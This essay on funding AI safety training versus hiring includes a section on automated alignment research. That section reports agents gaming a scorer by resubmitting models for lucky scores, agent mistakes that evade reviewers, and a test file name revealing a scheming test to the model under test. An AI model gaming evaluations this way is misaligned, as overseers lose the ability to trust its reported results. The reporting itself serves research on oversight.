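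The evidence on students is more directly relevant to training. In 1933 and 1934, the Nazi government dismissed about 18% of Germany's mathematics professors, many of them eminent. In *Quality matters*, Waldinger (2010) used the dismissals to estimate how much the quality of a department's professors affects its doctoral students. An increase of one standard deviation in that quality raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points and of becoming a full professor by 10 points, and added 6.3 lifetime citations. Times Higher Education reports that the students who had been working with highly cited professors suffered most.

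Losing department colleagues harmed established mathematicians and scientists much less. Waldinger's companion paper, *Peer Effects in Science*, found that professors' productivity depended strongly on the quality of their coauthors, who might work anywhere, but not on the quality of their own department. His explanation is that young researchers depend on the people at their university because they have no professional network outside it.

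German doctoral students relied on a professor for years, while an alignment fellow works with a mentor for ten weeks and can meet other researchers online or in a shared office. A good mentor probably has less effect during a fellowship than during a doctorate, though nobody has measured this. Some of the harm in Germany may also have come from the disruption of losing a supervisor partway through a degree. But most alignment fellows and junior staff are new to research, and Waldinger's results suggest that the quality of supervision matters most at that stage.

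Accepting weaker mentors is therefore a poor way to increase the number of training places. MATS now turns away most people who apply to be mentors, and should keep doing so unless it has evidence that those it rejects would supervise nearly as well as those it accepts. Waldinger's results also suggest that when a senior researcher moves to another organisation, the juniors she leaves behind lose much more than her colleagues, who may lose very little if her new employer lets them keep working with her. A funder who pays for such a move should find out who will supervise those juniors.

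## How short timelines and automated research change the choice

Alignment researchers can't assume, as biologists and mathematicians could, that their field will need people for decades. AI systems may soon do much of the work, and once they do it better than people, another human researcher adds little. People in the field call their guesses about when this will happen "timelines". A funder who expects it in two years has good reason to pay for people who are productive now, while one who expects it in twenty can wait for students to finish training.

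### How long training takes to pay off

Training takes longer to produce results than the length of a course suggests. According to *Is the time crunch for AI safety movement building now?*, organisers plan, run, improve and enlarge a programme and put several cohorts through it, and the participants then have to advance in their careers. A short timeline hurts new programmes most, because they have all these steps ahead of them. A donor who pays for more places on an existing fellowship skips the first few.

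In early 2025, *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* concluded that "fieldbuilding is on a deadline". It expects human safety researchers to be largely obsolete once AI can do 99% of the jobs people now do remotely. It therefore advises student groups to concentrate on graduate students and skilled researchers who could have a real effect within two to three years. Technically able students who need longer might do better in AI governance, where there is less to learn first. One reader thought this undervalued undergraduates, arguing that people with little experience of AI safety have often done some of the best work and that, over two years, undergraduates will often look more promising than graduate students.

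A more pessimistic reader of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* expects AI to outperform the best human experts in 2028, and guessed that perhaps half of the people who start on AI safety in the next year will "forever lag behind frontier AI systems in AI research ability". The reader would already put less effort into the earliest steps of the pipeline. Someone replied that newcomers are bright people who use AI models to make up for missing experience, and don't need five years of research to be useful. The reader accepted this, and agreed that the prediction applies much less to policy and communications. But newcomers who can't help with research will struggle to find mentors, and even managing a team of AI agents takes some knowledge of AI safety. The reader expects that another agent could soon replace a manager who lacks that knowledge.

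When someone else asked about timelines, Bergal answered that many people do useful work within a year, with a partial exception for work with school pupils. She and the pessimistic reader could both be right. If someone starts in January 2027, becomes useful a year later and falls behind AI at the end of 2028, the field gets one year of useful work from them.

The useful years left after the delay can be estimated for different kinds of spending. Suppose a donor pays for four people in January 2027, and human research stops adding much at the end of 2028, 2033 or 2045. The delays in this table are guesses:

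| | Delay | Useful years by end of 2028 | By end of 2033 | By end of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior hire from outside the field | 6 months | 1.5 | 6.5 | 18.5 |
| Fellowship | 1 year | 1 | 6 | 18 |
| First course | 3 years | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Doctorate | 5 years | 0 | 2 | 14 |

If the date is 2045, the delays hardly matter and the course is probably the best buy because it costs so little. If the date is 2028, the course produces nothing unless the student is one of Bergal's quick starters. The senior hire is useful soonest, and she could also supervise juniors, whom the table leaves out. Senior generalists may need less than six months, since several participants in *AI safety is maturing* thought such people could learn enough about AI safety for most generalist posts in weeks.

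The table understates the value of a doctorate because doctoral students do research during their training. If a student is half as productive as a working researcher during the five years, its figures become 1, 4.5 and 16.5, and the doctorate equals the fellowship for 2028. This assumes that the thesis is relevant to alignment. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* warns that students may not get to work on alignment, and that the most advanced models are harder to study from a university. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* objects to a commitment of three to seven years, but *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* points out that students can leave if something better comes up. Doctorates may also produce more of the research leaders the field lacks. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* argues that the usual alternatives are much worse at teaching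 people to lead research.

A short timeline also changes the funding rule from the earlier model. That model spread the hypothetical fellowship's cost over five years of work, and the fellowship was better value than a research manager who made room for six juniors if the chance of a shortage of acceptable applicants was above 43%. With only one useful year left, the threshold rises to 79%, because the fellowship's whole cost then counts against a single year of work. The manager's salary pays for supervision one year at a time, so a short timeline doesn't raise its annual cost.

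Short timelines favour programmes that mostly bring people into the field sooner. A fellow who would have entered the field anyway but starts six months earlier adds half a useful year, whether the date is 2028 or 2045. That is half of what an entirely new fellow adds by the end of 2028, but less than 3% of what one adds by the end of 2045. Kidd's complaint that cost per additional researcher ignores speed is therefore strong if the date is 2028 but weak if it is 2045.

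### Which date to plan for

Nobody can rule out any of the three dates. Bergal's pessimistic reader chose 2028. In November 2023, Ajeya Cotra's median estimate for when AI could do 99% of remote jobs was late 2036. But by January 2025, AI had improved almost twice as fast as she expected at tasks that take experts several hours.

Daniel Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, but his forecast quoted in the advice to university groups still gave a 24% chance that the AI he was forecasting would arrive after 2035 or never, alongside a 50% chance that it would arrive by the end of 2027. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, the same forecast implies a 29% chance that it arrives in 2027 or 2028 and a 39% chance that it arrives after 2035 or never. These are not his current odds, since he has had nearly two years of new evidence.

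Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares how much difference someone could make if AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, without estimating how likely each date is. The answer depends on what that person has to offer. Researchers and policy experts who can start immediately probably have the most influence over the risk of an AI takeover if the date is 2027, while donors probably have more if it is 2035, because two years is too short to start enough projects and train enough people to use tens of billions of dollars well. Forethought also estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30% to 50% more valuable if automation came in 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because slower change makes it harder for a few people to seize power.

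Forethought describes these notes as rough, but they undermine the argument that donors should fund only what produces results by 2028 because AI may arrive then. A donor who thinks 2028 and 2035 equally likely could reasonably spend more on preparing for 2035, since fellowships and courses would have time to work by then.

Planning only for an early date does harm if that date turns out to be wrong. In 2023 Justen, Base and Li, of the Centre for Effective Altruism, asked 54 AI safety experts whether the field should sprint for a year or two or pace itself. Of the 19 who replied, about eight wanted to pace the work because they expected opportunities to remain good for five to ten years, while four or five thought the next one or two years were especially important. If funders had stopped paying for introductory courses in order to sprint, the field would have lost people who, after a three-year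 delay, are starting research jobs now. The advice to university groups is to keep written records and prepare successors even if organisers expect AI soon, because handing over a student group is much easier than restarting one that has closed.

### What employers expect from automation

AI may change which people are worth hiring well before it replaces all of them. In Teichman's interviews for MATS, some teams at frontier AI companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years. They were moving towards agents that build whole software features on their own. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools because they could see when the AI's code was badly designed, whereas juniors often accepted code that someone later had to rewrite.

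The interviewees therefore expect demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, and demand to rise for research taste, strategic judgement and skill in directing AI systems. Most technical teams now want people who can run experiments quickly within an existing research programme. Most of the technical organisations expect people who come up with new lines of research to become more valuable within two years. A typical organisation has needed only one such person, its founder, and hired everyone else to carry out the founder's programme. Demand is also growing for people who manage projects and turn technical work into action, especially in governance.

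When a reader asked whether the predictions in MATS's 2024 report had come true, Teichman said he had not checked formally, but his impression was that they had been right in direction. He said AI companies still want fast experimenters, but acknowledged that AI will largely replace those skills within a few years. Employers' expectations can help someone choose what to learn, but they don't guarantee jobs. An organisation that says it will value originators may still have room for only one or two research programmes.

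### Two tests of automated alignment research

AI agents can already do some alignment research from start to finish. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an April experiment on teaching a strong model using a weaker one, as people may one day have to teach systems cleverer than themselves. Two researchers spent seven days refining existing methods and closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could achieve. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days and closed 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also worked well on mathematics and moderately well on code, but it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic used it to train Claude Sonnet 4.

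In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) reported a broader experiment in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known failures in small open models, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get round safety training. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five public tests and rejected the method if it had made the model significantly worse at general tasks.

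The agents reduced all ten failures. Their leading methods also beat the untrained models on tests the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. They averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents found a better method than the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average.

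Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%. The human figure is the average of six proposals, and the agents' best method was only about 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts and partly luck, since the scores were noisy. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability, but a single trial run might have revealed the problem. The strongest alignment researchers may also do better than the 28 in this study.

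Another result from the study matters more for hiring because employers expect people to keep setting research directions. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both sets did about equally well. However, all the agents had read the same human-written research, and people had already decided which failures to work on and how to score them. The result suggests that human direction adds little once someone has defined how to score progress on an alignment problem.

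The August study also came closer than the April one to affecting a real product. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Training on that data closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, while Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72% in the released version. Both figures cover only the ten failures, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

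### One senior researcher directing many agents

An agent in the August study cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, not counting the chips that trained the models. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200. At those prices, an organisation short of supervisors might give its senior researchers agents instead of juniors.

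How far this can go depends on how long it takes to check the agents' work. A senior researcher with 12 hours a week for supervision, as in the earlier model, would need more than six weeks to spend half an hour on each of 150 methods. She would need one afternoon if she trusted the scores and read only the winning method.

Often she won't be able to trust the scores. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that alignment depends on judgements that have no clear test and that people often get wrong. Nobody can safely give a very capable AI the chance to betray its users to see whether it would, so researchers test it in artificial situations and then decide how much the results prove. They also have to combine many such results, which may all share the same mistaken assumption. Irving of Resolution coauthored the paper.

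Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors to be harder to spot than people's. Training rewards agents for work that reviewers approve, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming under the file name "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Chen and colleagues also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance.

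Agents can therefore replace juniors on problems where results can be scored reliably. On other problems, they give the same few senior people more work to check, which worsens the shortage of supervision. After its April experiment, Anthropic suggested that evaluating results, rather than thinking of ideas, could become the main constraint on alignment research. The researcher David Demitri Africa would therefore hire people who can build tools for AI labour or are very good at getting work out of Claude, and perhaps people who have managed others. Some of the experienced managers whom AI safety employers now turn away might suit these jobs.

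### Whether AI helps juniors learn

A summary of a software industry retreat, published by Willison (2026), directly conflicts with Teichman's account of juniors and AI tools. The participants thought juniors were more profitable than ever, because AI shortens the early months when they cost more than they contribute. They also thought juniors used the tools better than senior engineers did, because they had no old habits to unlearn. They worried more about mid-career engineers who had never learned the fundamentals.

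Both accounts are opinions, mostly about writing software. They may also describe different things, since a junior can produce working code sooner without learning to recognise a bad design.

AI could raise or lower the number of juniors each supervisor can take. If it answers half of a junior's questions, each supervisor in the earlier model can take six juniors instead of three, and next year's vacancies rise from 180 to 720. If juniors instead hand in so much unchecked AI output that each needs twice as much supervision, the field already has 90 more juniors than it can supervise. An employer could find out which is closer to the truth by recording how long supervisors spend on each junior, including time spent redoing work. No alignment organisation appears to have published such a record.

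### Computing instead of salaries

A funder can also buy AI labour directly. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, by a member of Apollo Research, calls for projects that can each spend $100 million or more on computing or access to AI models, provided the work clearly helps safety. Forethought explains that once an AI system can do a job, an employer can have as many equally skilled copies as it can pay for, without recruiting anyone.

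At the April experiment's cost of $22 an hour, $100 million would buy about 4.5 million hours of agents' work, or about 2,300 working years. The same money would pay about 670 people $150,000 each for a year. If a person needed one hour to check every 50 hours of agents' work, a ratio invented for illustration, checking everything would take about 90,000 hours. That is all the supervision the model's original 150 senior researchers can give in a year. Without experienced people to check the results, much of the grant would pay for research that nobody can safely rely on.

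Like MATS, Anthropic's fellows programme spends heavily on computing. According to Granted AI's *The AI Alignment Funding Boom*, its fellows are paid $3,850 a week and receive about $15,000 a month in computing. The UK's AI Security Institute also pays for both people and computing through its Alignment Project, a £27 million fund with contributions from OpenAI, Microsoft and others.

Whether spending more on computing means hiring fewer people depends on what a funder is short of. An organisation with a fixed budget has to choose between a junior's salary and a larger computing bill. A very large funder may have enough money for both but lack staff to assess the grants. A commenter on *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* made this point about Coefficient Giving, where time spent on automation projects would leave less for other grants. Another commenter asked why donors should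 pay for automated safety research when AI companies have the best models, plenty of money and their own safety teams. As with training, donors add most by funding work the companies won't.

### Where the next senior researchers would come from

If agents are cheaper than juniors, each organisation has a reason to stop hiring juniors and rely on others to train the senior people it will need later. *Junior engineers tragedy of the commons* describes the same danger in software. Companies keep senior engineers to check the AI's code and leave junior posts unfilled, until the profession runs out of experienced engineers. A course is a poor substitute for a junior post because much of what juniors learn comes from solving problems beside someone more experienced.

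The earlier model, which starts with 150 supervisors and 450 juniors, shows how soon the field would have fewer supervisors if it stopped hiring juniors in January 2027. By the end of 2028 it would have 198, compared with 216 if it had kept hiring. The number would peak at 209 after four years, when few juniors would be left to promote, and then decline. The field would have 193 supervisors instead of 537 by the end of 2033, and 75 by the end of 2045.

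If the relevant date is 2028, the field can stop hiring juniors and lose few senior researchers. But it would have 288 juniors instead of 648, and agents would have to do the missing juniors' work. If the date is 2033 or later, the lack of juniors becomes a serious problem unless the field can recruit senior people from universities and industry. Many of those recruits would first have to learn what makes a good alignment project.

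The shortage would also stop mattering if AI could replace senior researchers' judgement before 2033. But someone would have to decide whether the AI's judgement is good enough, and Bowkis and colleagues think this is the kind of decision people get wrong. Even late in the process, they expect people to evaluate the agents' research and choose what to fund, much as a grant committee does. A field with few experienced people left would struggle to do this.

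Juniors could learn some of that judgement by directing agents themselves. A junior who can test ten ideas in a week quickly finds out which of her guesses were wrong, whereas running the experiments herself might take a year. She would learn most about problems with clear scores, where agents need the least direction, so a supervisor would still need to discuss the harder cases with her. An organisation has little reason to pay for this if the junior may leave for an AI company once she is useful. A funder who thinks 2033 or later is reasonably likely could pay for a fixed number of these posts each year, including the supervisor's time.

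## How much money is coming, and who can give it out

Funders have to choose between fellowships and junior posts only if they cannot afford all the good ones. Many leaders in the field say that money is no longer short.

### Whether money is scarce

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on AI risk and other threats to humanity's survival. Attendees share memos, and in 2026 the organisers reported that the memo writers broadly agreed that AI safety is short of talent rather than money. The organisers did not say how many memos made this point.

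They published this alongside a February 2026 survey of attendees, 59 of whom agreed to have their answers shared. The published questions were about which risks and kinds of work deserved more resources, not whether people or money were scarcer, so the survey doesn't support the conclusion about talent. Of the 59, 43 wanted more resources for the danger that people use AI to seize power. Respondents as a whole leaned slightly towards spending less on the danger that AI systems themselves take over, mainly because of those who thought AI would take longer to automate most jobs. Each respondent could also pick up to three kinds of work that most needed a large increase. Only 15% picked technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14, while advocacy and policy were near the top. A funder who trusted these answers would move money away from alignment research, but would learn nothing about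 whether to train researchers or employ them.

One critic said the organisers had chosen attendees partly because they shared views common around effective altruism and Constellation, which the critic thought represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. The organisers had also put memos by prominent members of that group on the reading list, and these memos argued for more work on human power grabs. The critic therefore objected to presenting the results as the views of the field's leaders. An organiser accepted the point about selection, but replied that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading the memos.

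A different kind of selection matters more for the question of money. Someone who leads an AI safety organisation has usually persuaded a funder to pay for it, so their next problem is likely to be hiring. The founders of Arkose, which closed for lack of money, would probably have written a different memo. Funders can have more money than they know how to spend while organisations they have rejected, or haven't had time to assess, run out of it.

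The organisers also did not say which kinds of talent were scarce. One respondent wanted more programmes for experienced people who could start and lead organisations, and thought these much more important than programmes for juniors. If the memo writers mostly meant experienced people like these, their agreement supports hiring senior staff at least as strongly as it supports fellowships.

### How funders divide their money now

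80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* reports that donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017. In 2025, Coefficient Giving alone gave more than $400 million, and it plans to give more than $1 billion in 2026. Bergal's capacity-building team at Coefficient, which now focuses mainly on AI, gave over $150 million in 2025. If nearly all of that went to AI, it was somewhat more than a third of Coefficient's AI safety grants, about the same as the team's share of the staff.

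The remaining $250 million or so went mostly to technical research and policy. Coefficient had not published even the $400 million total by August 2026, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the remainder helped organisations hire. One grant can also change the balance, since the $160 million for Resolution is more than Bergal's whole team gave away in 2025.

Other funders are much smaller for now. The £27 million in the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is roughly a tenth of what Coefficient gave in 2025. The OpenAI Foundation controls hundreds of billions of dollars and could outspend all of them, but alignment is only one of many things it could fund.

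Grants are harder to divide into training and expansion than these totals imply, because some grantees help with both. Bergal's largest grantees include MATS, Constellation and the research nonprofit FAR.AI's events. Constellation trains fellows and provides offices for established organisations. MATS pays research managers who save mentors some time, and researchers at FAR.AI's events may meet future employees or employers.

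In another example, Julian Hazell, then at Coefficient Giving, noticed that fellowships had a good record and thought the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, was well placed to run one on practical policy skills. Its staff had already considered the idea, and his advice and a grant persuaded them to go ahead. The grant both expanded an existing organisation and paid to train newcomers.

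Funding salaries can also fund training. When governments set up AI safety institutes, they needed hundreds of people who understood both the technology and how to govern it. According to 80,000 Hours, many came from nonprofits and had learned the work through donor-funded fellowships or research jobs. A donor who funded those jobs only for the research would also have helped train future government staff.

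A funder can compare such grants better by ignoring their labels and estimating how many more acceptable job applicants each grant will produce, and how many more people it will allow the field to supervise.

### What Anthropic's listing may add

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. WLRN's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) puts the amount raised at more than $107 billion, including private sales to other companies. Nearly all of that money belongs to Anthropic, which will spend it on its business. Donations will come from shares that the company, its founders and its employees already hold or have set aside.

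| Source | Approximate value at $83 a share | Who decides how to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares | $112 billion | The seven founders |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic |
| Shares set aside to match employees' gifts | $46 billion | Employees, by choosing the charities |

AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) gives the founders' figure. The other two are share counts from UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* multiplied by the listing price. UA.News also cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees' own pledges add perhaps $23 billion. Anthropic gives three shares for every share donated by longer-serving employees, and one for every share donated by newer staff.

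Little of this is available yet. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders have already received about $2 billion before tax from selling 23.6 million shares in the offering. That is roughly twice what Coefficient planned to spend on AI safety in 2026, but the founders have not said publicly how much, if any, will go to alignment.

The Public Benefit Fund looks least likely to pay for alignment researchers. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, found that Anthropic had said little about which organisations or issues the fund would support, apart from ruling out lobbying and political giving. The fund might give to established charities or pay particular groups of people directly. Anthropic has also committed $200 million to studying AI's effects on workers, which is worthwhile but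 separate from alignment.

Employees' gifts are more promising. About half of the staff take part in the matching programme, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*, so there may be around 2,600 donors. If TechCrunch is right about the $23 billion, the average pledge is nearly $9 million before matching, though a few early employees probably account for much of the total. A pledge of that average size would cover most of a year's stipends and computing at MATS. TechCrunch's interviews suggested that much of the money would go to AI safety and to groups connected with effective altruism. But effective altruists also give to global health and animal welfare, and the philosopher Peter Singer, who has influenced many of them, hopes the new wealth will reduce extreme poverty.

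Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could together give $37 billion to $100 billion a year across all causes. If 1% went to AI safety, the field would get $370 million to $1 billion a year. 80,000 Hours thinks that even a small fraction would bring billions. That holds at the top of Ransohoff's range, where 2% would be $2 billion, but at the bottom it would take more than 5% to reach the same amount. A funder could sensibly plan for AI safety's income to double within a few years, but planning for tenfold growth would require much more confidence about what these donors want.

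The money given out may also fall short of what people have pledged. The Nasdaq fell by more than 11% between early October and the listing, and every figure in the table falls with Anthropic's share price. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have managed to give away everything they promised, though he expects this group to feel more urgency. Employees can also put shares into donor-advised funds, accounts from which a charity makes grants on the donor's advice. This commits the money to charity, but it may stay in the account for years.

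Depending on these donations would tie much of the field's income to one company, Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple behind Coefficient Giving, were also early investors in it, although they moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. A sharp fall in Anthropic's share price could reduce many donors' gifts at once, much as the collapse of FTX did. Organisations that test Anthropic's models also have a conflict of interest, because a harsh finding could reduce their funders' wealth. Those organisations should look for donors who have sold their shares or made their money elsewhere.

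### Preparing for the money

A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* argued that the expected donations are a reason to train people now, because once money is plentiful the field will lack good people and projects to fund, and training supplies them. Programmes take time to set up, and some, like MATS, get larger with each cohort. A funder can write a grant in a few weeks, but someone who takes a first course in 2027 may not be ready for a research job until 2030.

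*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gives reasons to start with organisations instead. The field can grow only if people found organisations or enlarge existing ones. Both require leaders and operations staff, and the field may not be producing enough of them. Many organisations still run on the improvised methods of a start-up, which they would need to change before taking on many more people.

To compare these two arguments roughly, suppose AI safety receives another $1 billion a year and spends it all on research posts that cost $250,000 each, including computing and overheads. That would pay for 4,000 more people. If each supervisor takes three juniors, 3,000 would be juniors and 1,000 would be supervisors. About 2,300 fellows finish programmes in 2026, so training at that rate could supply a large share of the juniors within two or three years, even allowing for people who attend several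 programmes or don't meet employers' standards. Supervisors are much harder to find. In the earlier model, only 45 juniors a year are promoted at first, so a decade of promotions would produce well under 1,000 supervisors.

The commenter is therefore right that preparing people takes longer than preparing grants, but the people who take longest to prepare learn mostly on the job. A junior hired in 2027 might supervise others by 2030 or 2031. Putting another 1,000 people through introductory courses would not produce supervisors sooner, but courses that turn experienced managers from other fields into supervisors would, and so would jobs for promising fellows who can't find one now. Some of the best preparation for a surge is therefore training by Bergal's definition, and some is employment.

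Expanding organisations too early also has risks. If an organisation hires for money that never arrives, it has to dismiss people, as Redwood did after growing faster than it could manage. A fellow who finishes training and can't find a job has lost only a few months. So if Anthropic's shares fall or its staff give to other causes, training too many researchers does less harm than expanding organisations too much.

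A funder can limit the harm from the other mistake by paying for managers before researchers. Giving 50 organisations a head of operations and a research manager, at $200,000 per person, would cost $20 million a year, about 2% of what Coefficient planned to give in 2026. Those organisations could grow faster if the donations came, and their existing researchers would have more help even if they didn't. The obstacle is finding 100 suitable people without simply bidding up their pay.

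The expected money also gives today's donors less reason to save. If good projects will soon find funding easily, a dollar is worth more now, especially if it pays for experience that later donors can't buy quickly. That reasoning doesn't apply to donors who support work that Anthropic's staff are unlikely to fund, such as research critical of Anthropic, and they might do better to save some of their money.

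The listing may also directly increase the supply of supervisors. Hundreds of people at Anthropic and OpenAI care about AI safety, and some Anthropic staff will soon be rich enough to work anywhere. A few might leave to lead teams at nonprofits whose salaries were previously too low to attract them. Nobody knows how many would, but a funder could find out cheaply by asking them before spring 2027.

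### The shortage of grantmakers

Hazell, who moved from Coefficient Giving to the Astralis Foundation, a smaller funder, estimated in March 2026 that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He spent about 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. Including programme leaders and advisers would raise it to perhaps 70 to 90. About 33 of them work at Coefficient, if Bergal's 11 colleagues are a third of its AI grantmaking staff.

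Those 30 to 60 people would have more than $1 billion to give away in 2026, or at least $17 million to $33 million each. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, told prospective applicants that a new AI grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. He said that if Coefficient hired one fewer grantmaker, that money would usually stay in an account for another year. Hazell says he regularly saw proposals that might have been good enough to fund wait too long or fail because nobody had time to assess them properly.

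Most of this evidence comes from people trying to recruit grantmakers. 80,000 Hours gets most of its money from Coefficient, and a former Coefficient employee wrote its guide. A shortage of staff also doesn't set a firm limit on how much a funder can spend. Coefficient planned to give at least twice as much in 2026 as in 2025, and its staff are unlikely to have doubled in that time. Bergal's team gave away about $14 million per person in 2025, less than half of Muehlhauser's figure for a newcomer.

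Still, the complaint has been consistent for years. Cotra described much the same problem in 2023, and Favaloro, who set up a second technical team at Open Philanthropy, agreed that staff time had limited its technical grants too much. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Coefficient's technical team later tripled in a year, while Longview Philanthropy went from 4 grantmakers to 10. Zurek suspects that the teams couldn't grow much faster without making worse decisions, though neither funder has said so.

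Grantmaking teams, like research teams, are limited by how much time their senior staff have. Junior staff can investigate more proposals, but someone senior has to approve the results. In *$500M+/year in GCR spending*, a discussion of work at Open Philanthropy, an employee said that grants were slow partly because the senior people who approved them had so little time. Hiring more junior staff would then leave more finished investigations waiting for approval, unless senior staff let junior staff approve some grants themselves.

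Recruiting senior grantmakers takes people from other jobs that are hard to fill. *What’s wrong with grantmaking?* argues that the people best able to judge what the field needs already have important jobs and rarely want to leave them. A governance grantmaker gave Zurek the same reason for hiring young people and letting them learn. Critics reply that some of these young grantmakers have little experience of the political work they fund. Few experienced people want to do the job full-time, but more would do it for about ten hours a week. Part-time grantmakers cost more to recruit per hour worked, but a research leader who took on some grantmaking could keep supervising juniors.

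Very little training exists for grantmakers. 80,000 Hours could name only two programmes: one from Ambitious Impact, which teaches several philanthropic skills, and Constellation's Astra Fellowship, which has included projects connected with grantmaking. Some people who expect a surge of donations want a fellowship for grantmakers. Unlike most AI safety training, it could increase the number of jobs, because its graduates could find good research leaders who have no money and fund teams that would otherwise not exist.

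### How a shortage of grantmakers affects the choice

When grantmakers are shorter of time than of money, they will prefer grants that use a lot of money per hour of investigation, which favours large training programmes. At current rates, the stipends and computing for MATS's three fellowships a year would cost about $10.8 million, which one team could assess as a single grant. The same money would pay for 54 research managers at $200,000 each, but they might work at dozens of organisations, each with its own leader, plans and weaknesses to investigate. The research managers could be the better use of the money and still go unfunded because choosing where to put them takes too long.

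Larger grants to research organisations would reduce this bias. A grantmaker who funds 21 organisations would have 21 renewals a year if each grant lasted one year, but only seven if each lasted three, and she could spend the time saved looking for new projects. The organisations would also find it easier to offer permanent jobs, which matters to a senior researcher deciding whether to leave a secure post. But the funder would take longer to notice that an organisation was doing poorly. Redwood's first large grant paid for much work that its leaders later regretted, and stricter annual reviews might have stopped some of it sooner.

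Very large grants also suit only a few recipients. A funder who made only grants the size of Resolution's would miss projects like MATS in its early days. Coefficient's first grant to MATS, in 2019, was $250,000, and the first MATS cohort had five fellows. Investigating a grant that small can take as long as investigating one ten times larger, so busy teams are most tempted to drop the small ones.

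Regranting, the Manifund scheme that gave Apollo and Timaeus early money, moves some of those small decisions to outside experts. Manifund's *Reviewing AI safety regranting* puts each expert's budget at $50,000 to $400,000. Manifund looks for projects that are just starting, need money quickly and might be overlooked by Coefficient. The experts often know the people they fund, so they can decide quickly, but they may also favour their friends.

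Regranting on this scale can't absorb a surge of donations. Giving away $1 billion in budgets of $400,000 would take 2,500 experts, more than twice as many people as McAleese counted in the whole field. With budgets of $5 million it would take 200, but each expert would need to investigate much more carefully. Regranting is more useful for finding new small projects, which funders with larger budgets can expand if they work.

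Anthropic's employees could also become regrantors with their own money. Many of them know which researchers do good work, and they don't need anyone's approval to give. A donor who pays one strong researcher's salary for three years needs to judge only one person. If the employees all give to the same few funds instead, the same 30 to 60 grantmakers will have to give out much more money, and they will have even more influence over what alignment researchers work on.

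A large unrestricted grant also lets the organisation that receives it choose between training and hiring. Its leaders know whether a post is empty because they lack a supervisor, an acceptable candidate or money for the salary, while a grantmaker can only estimate this. They could spend the grant on a research manager, a few trial posts or their own fellowship. However, they have little reason to train people who will work elsewhere. A funder who wants that training would have to ask for it and pay for the supervisors' time.
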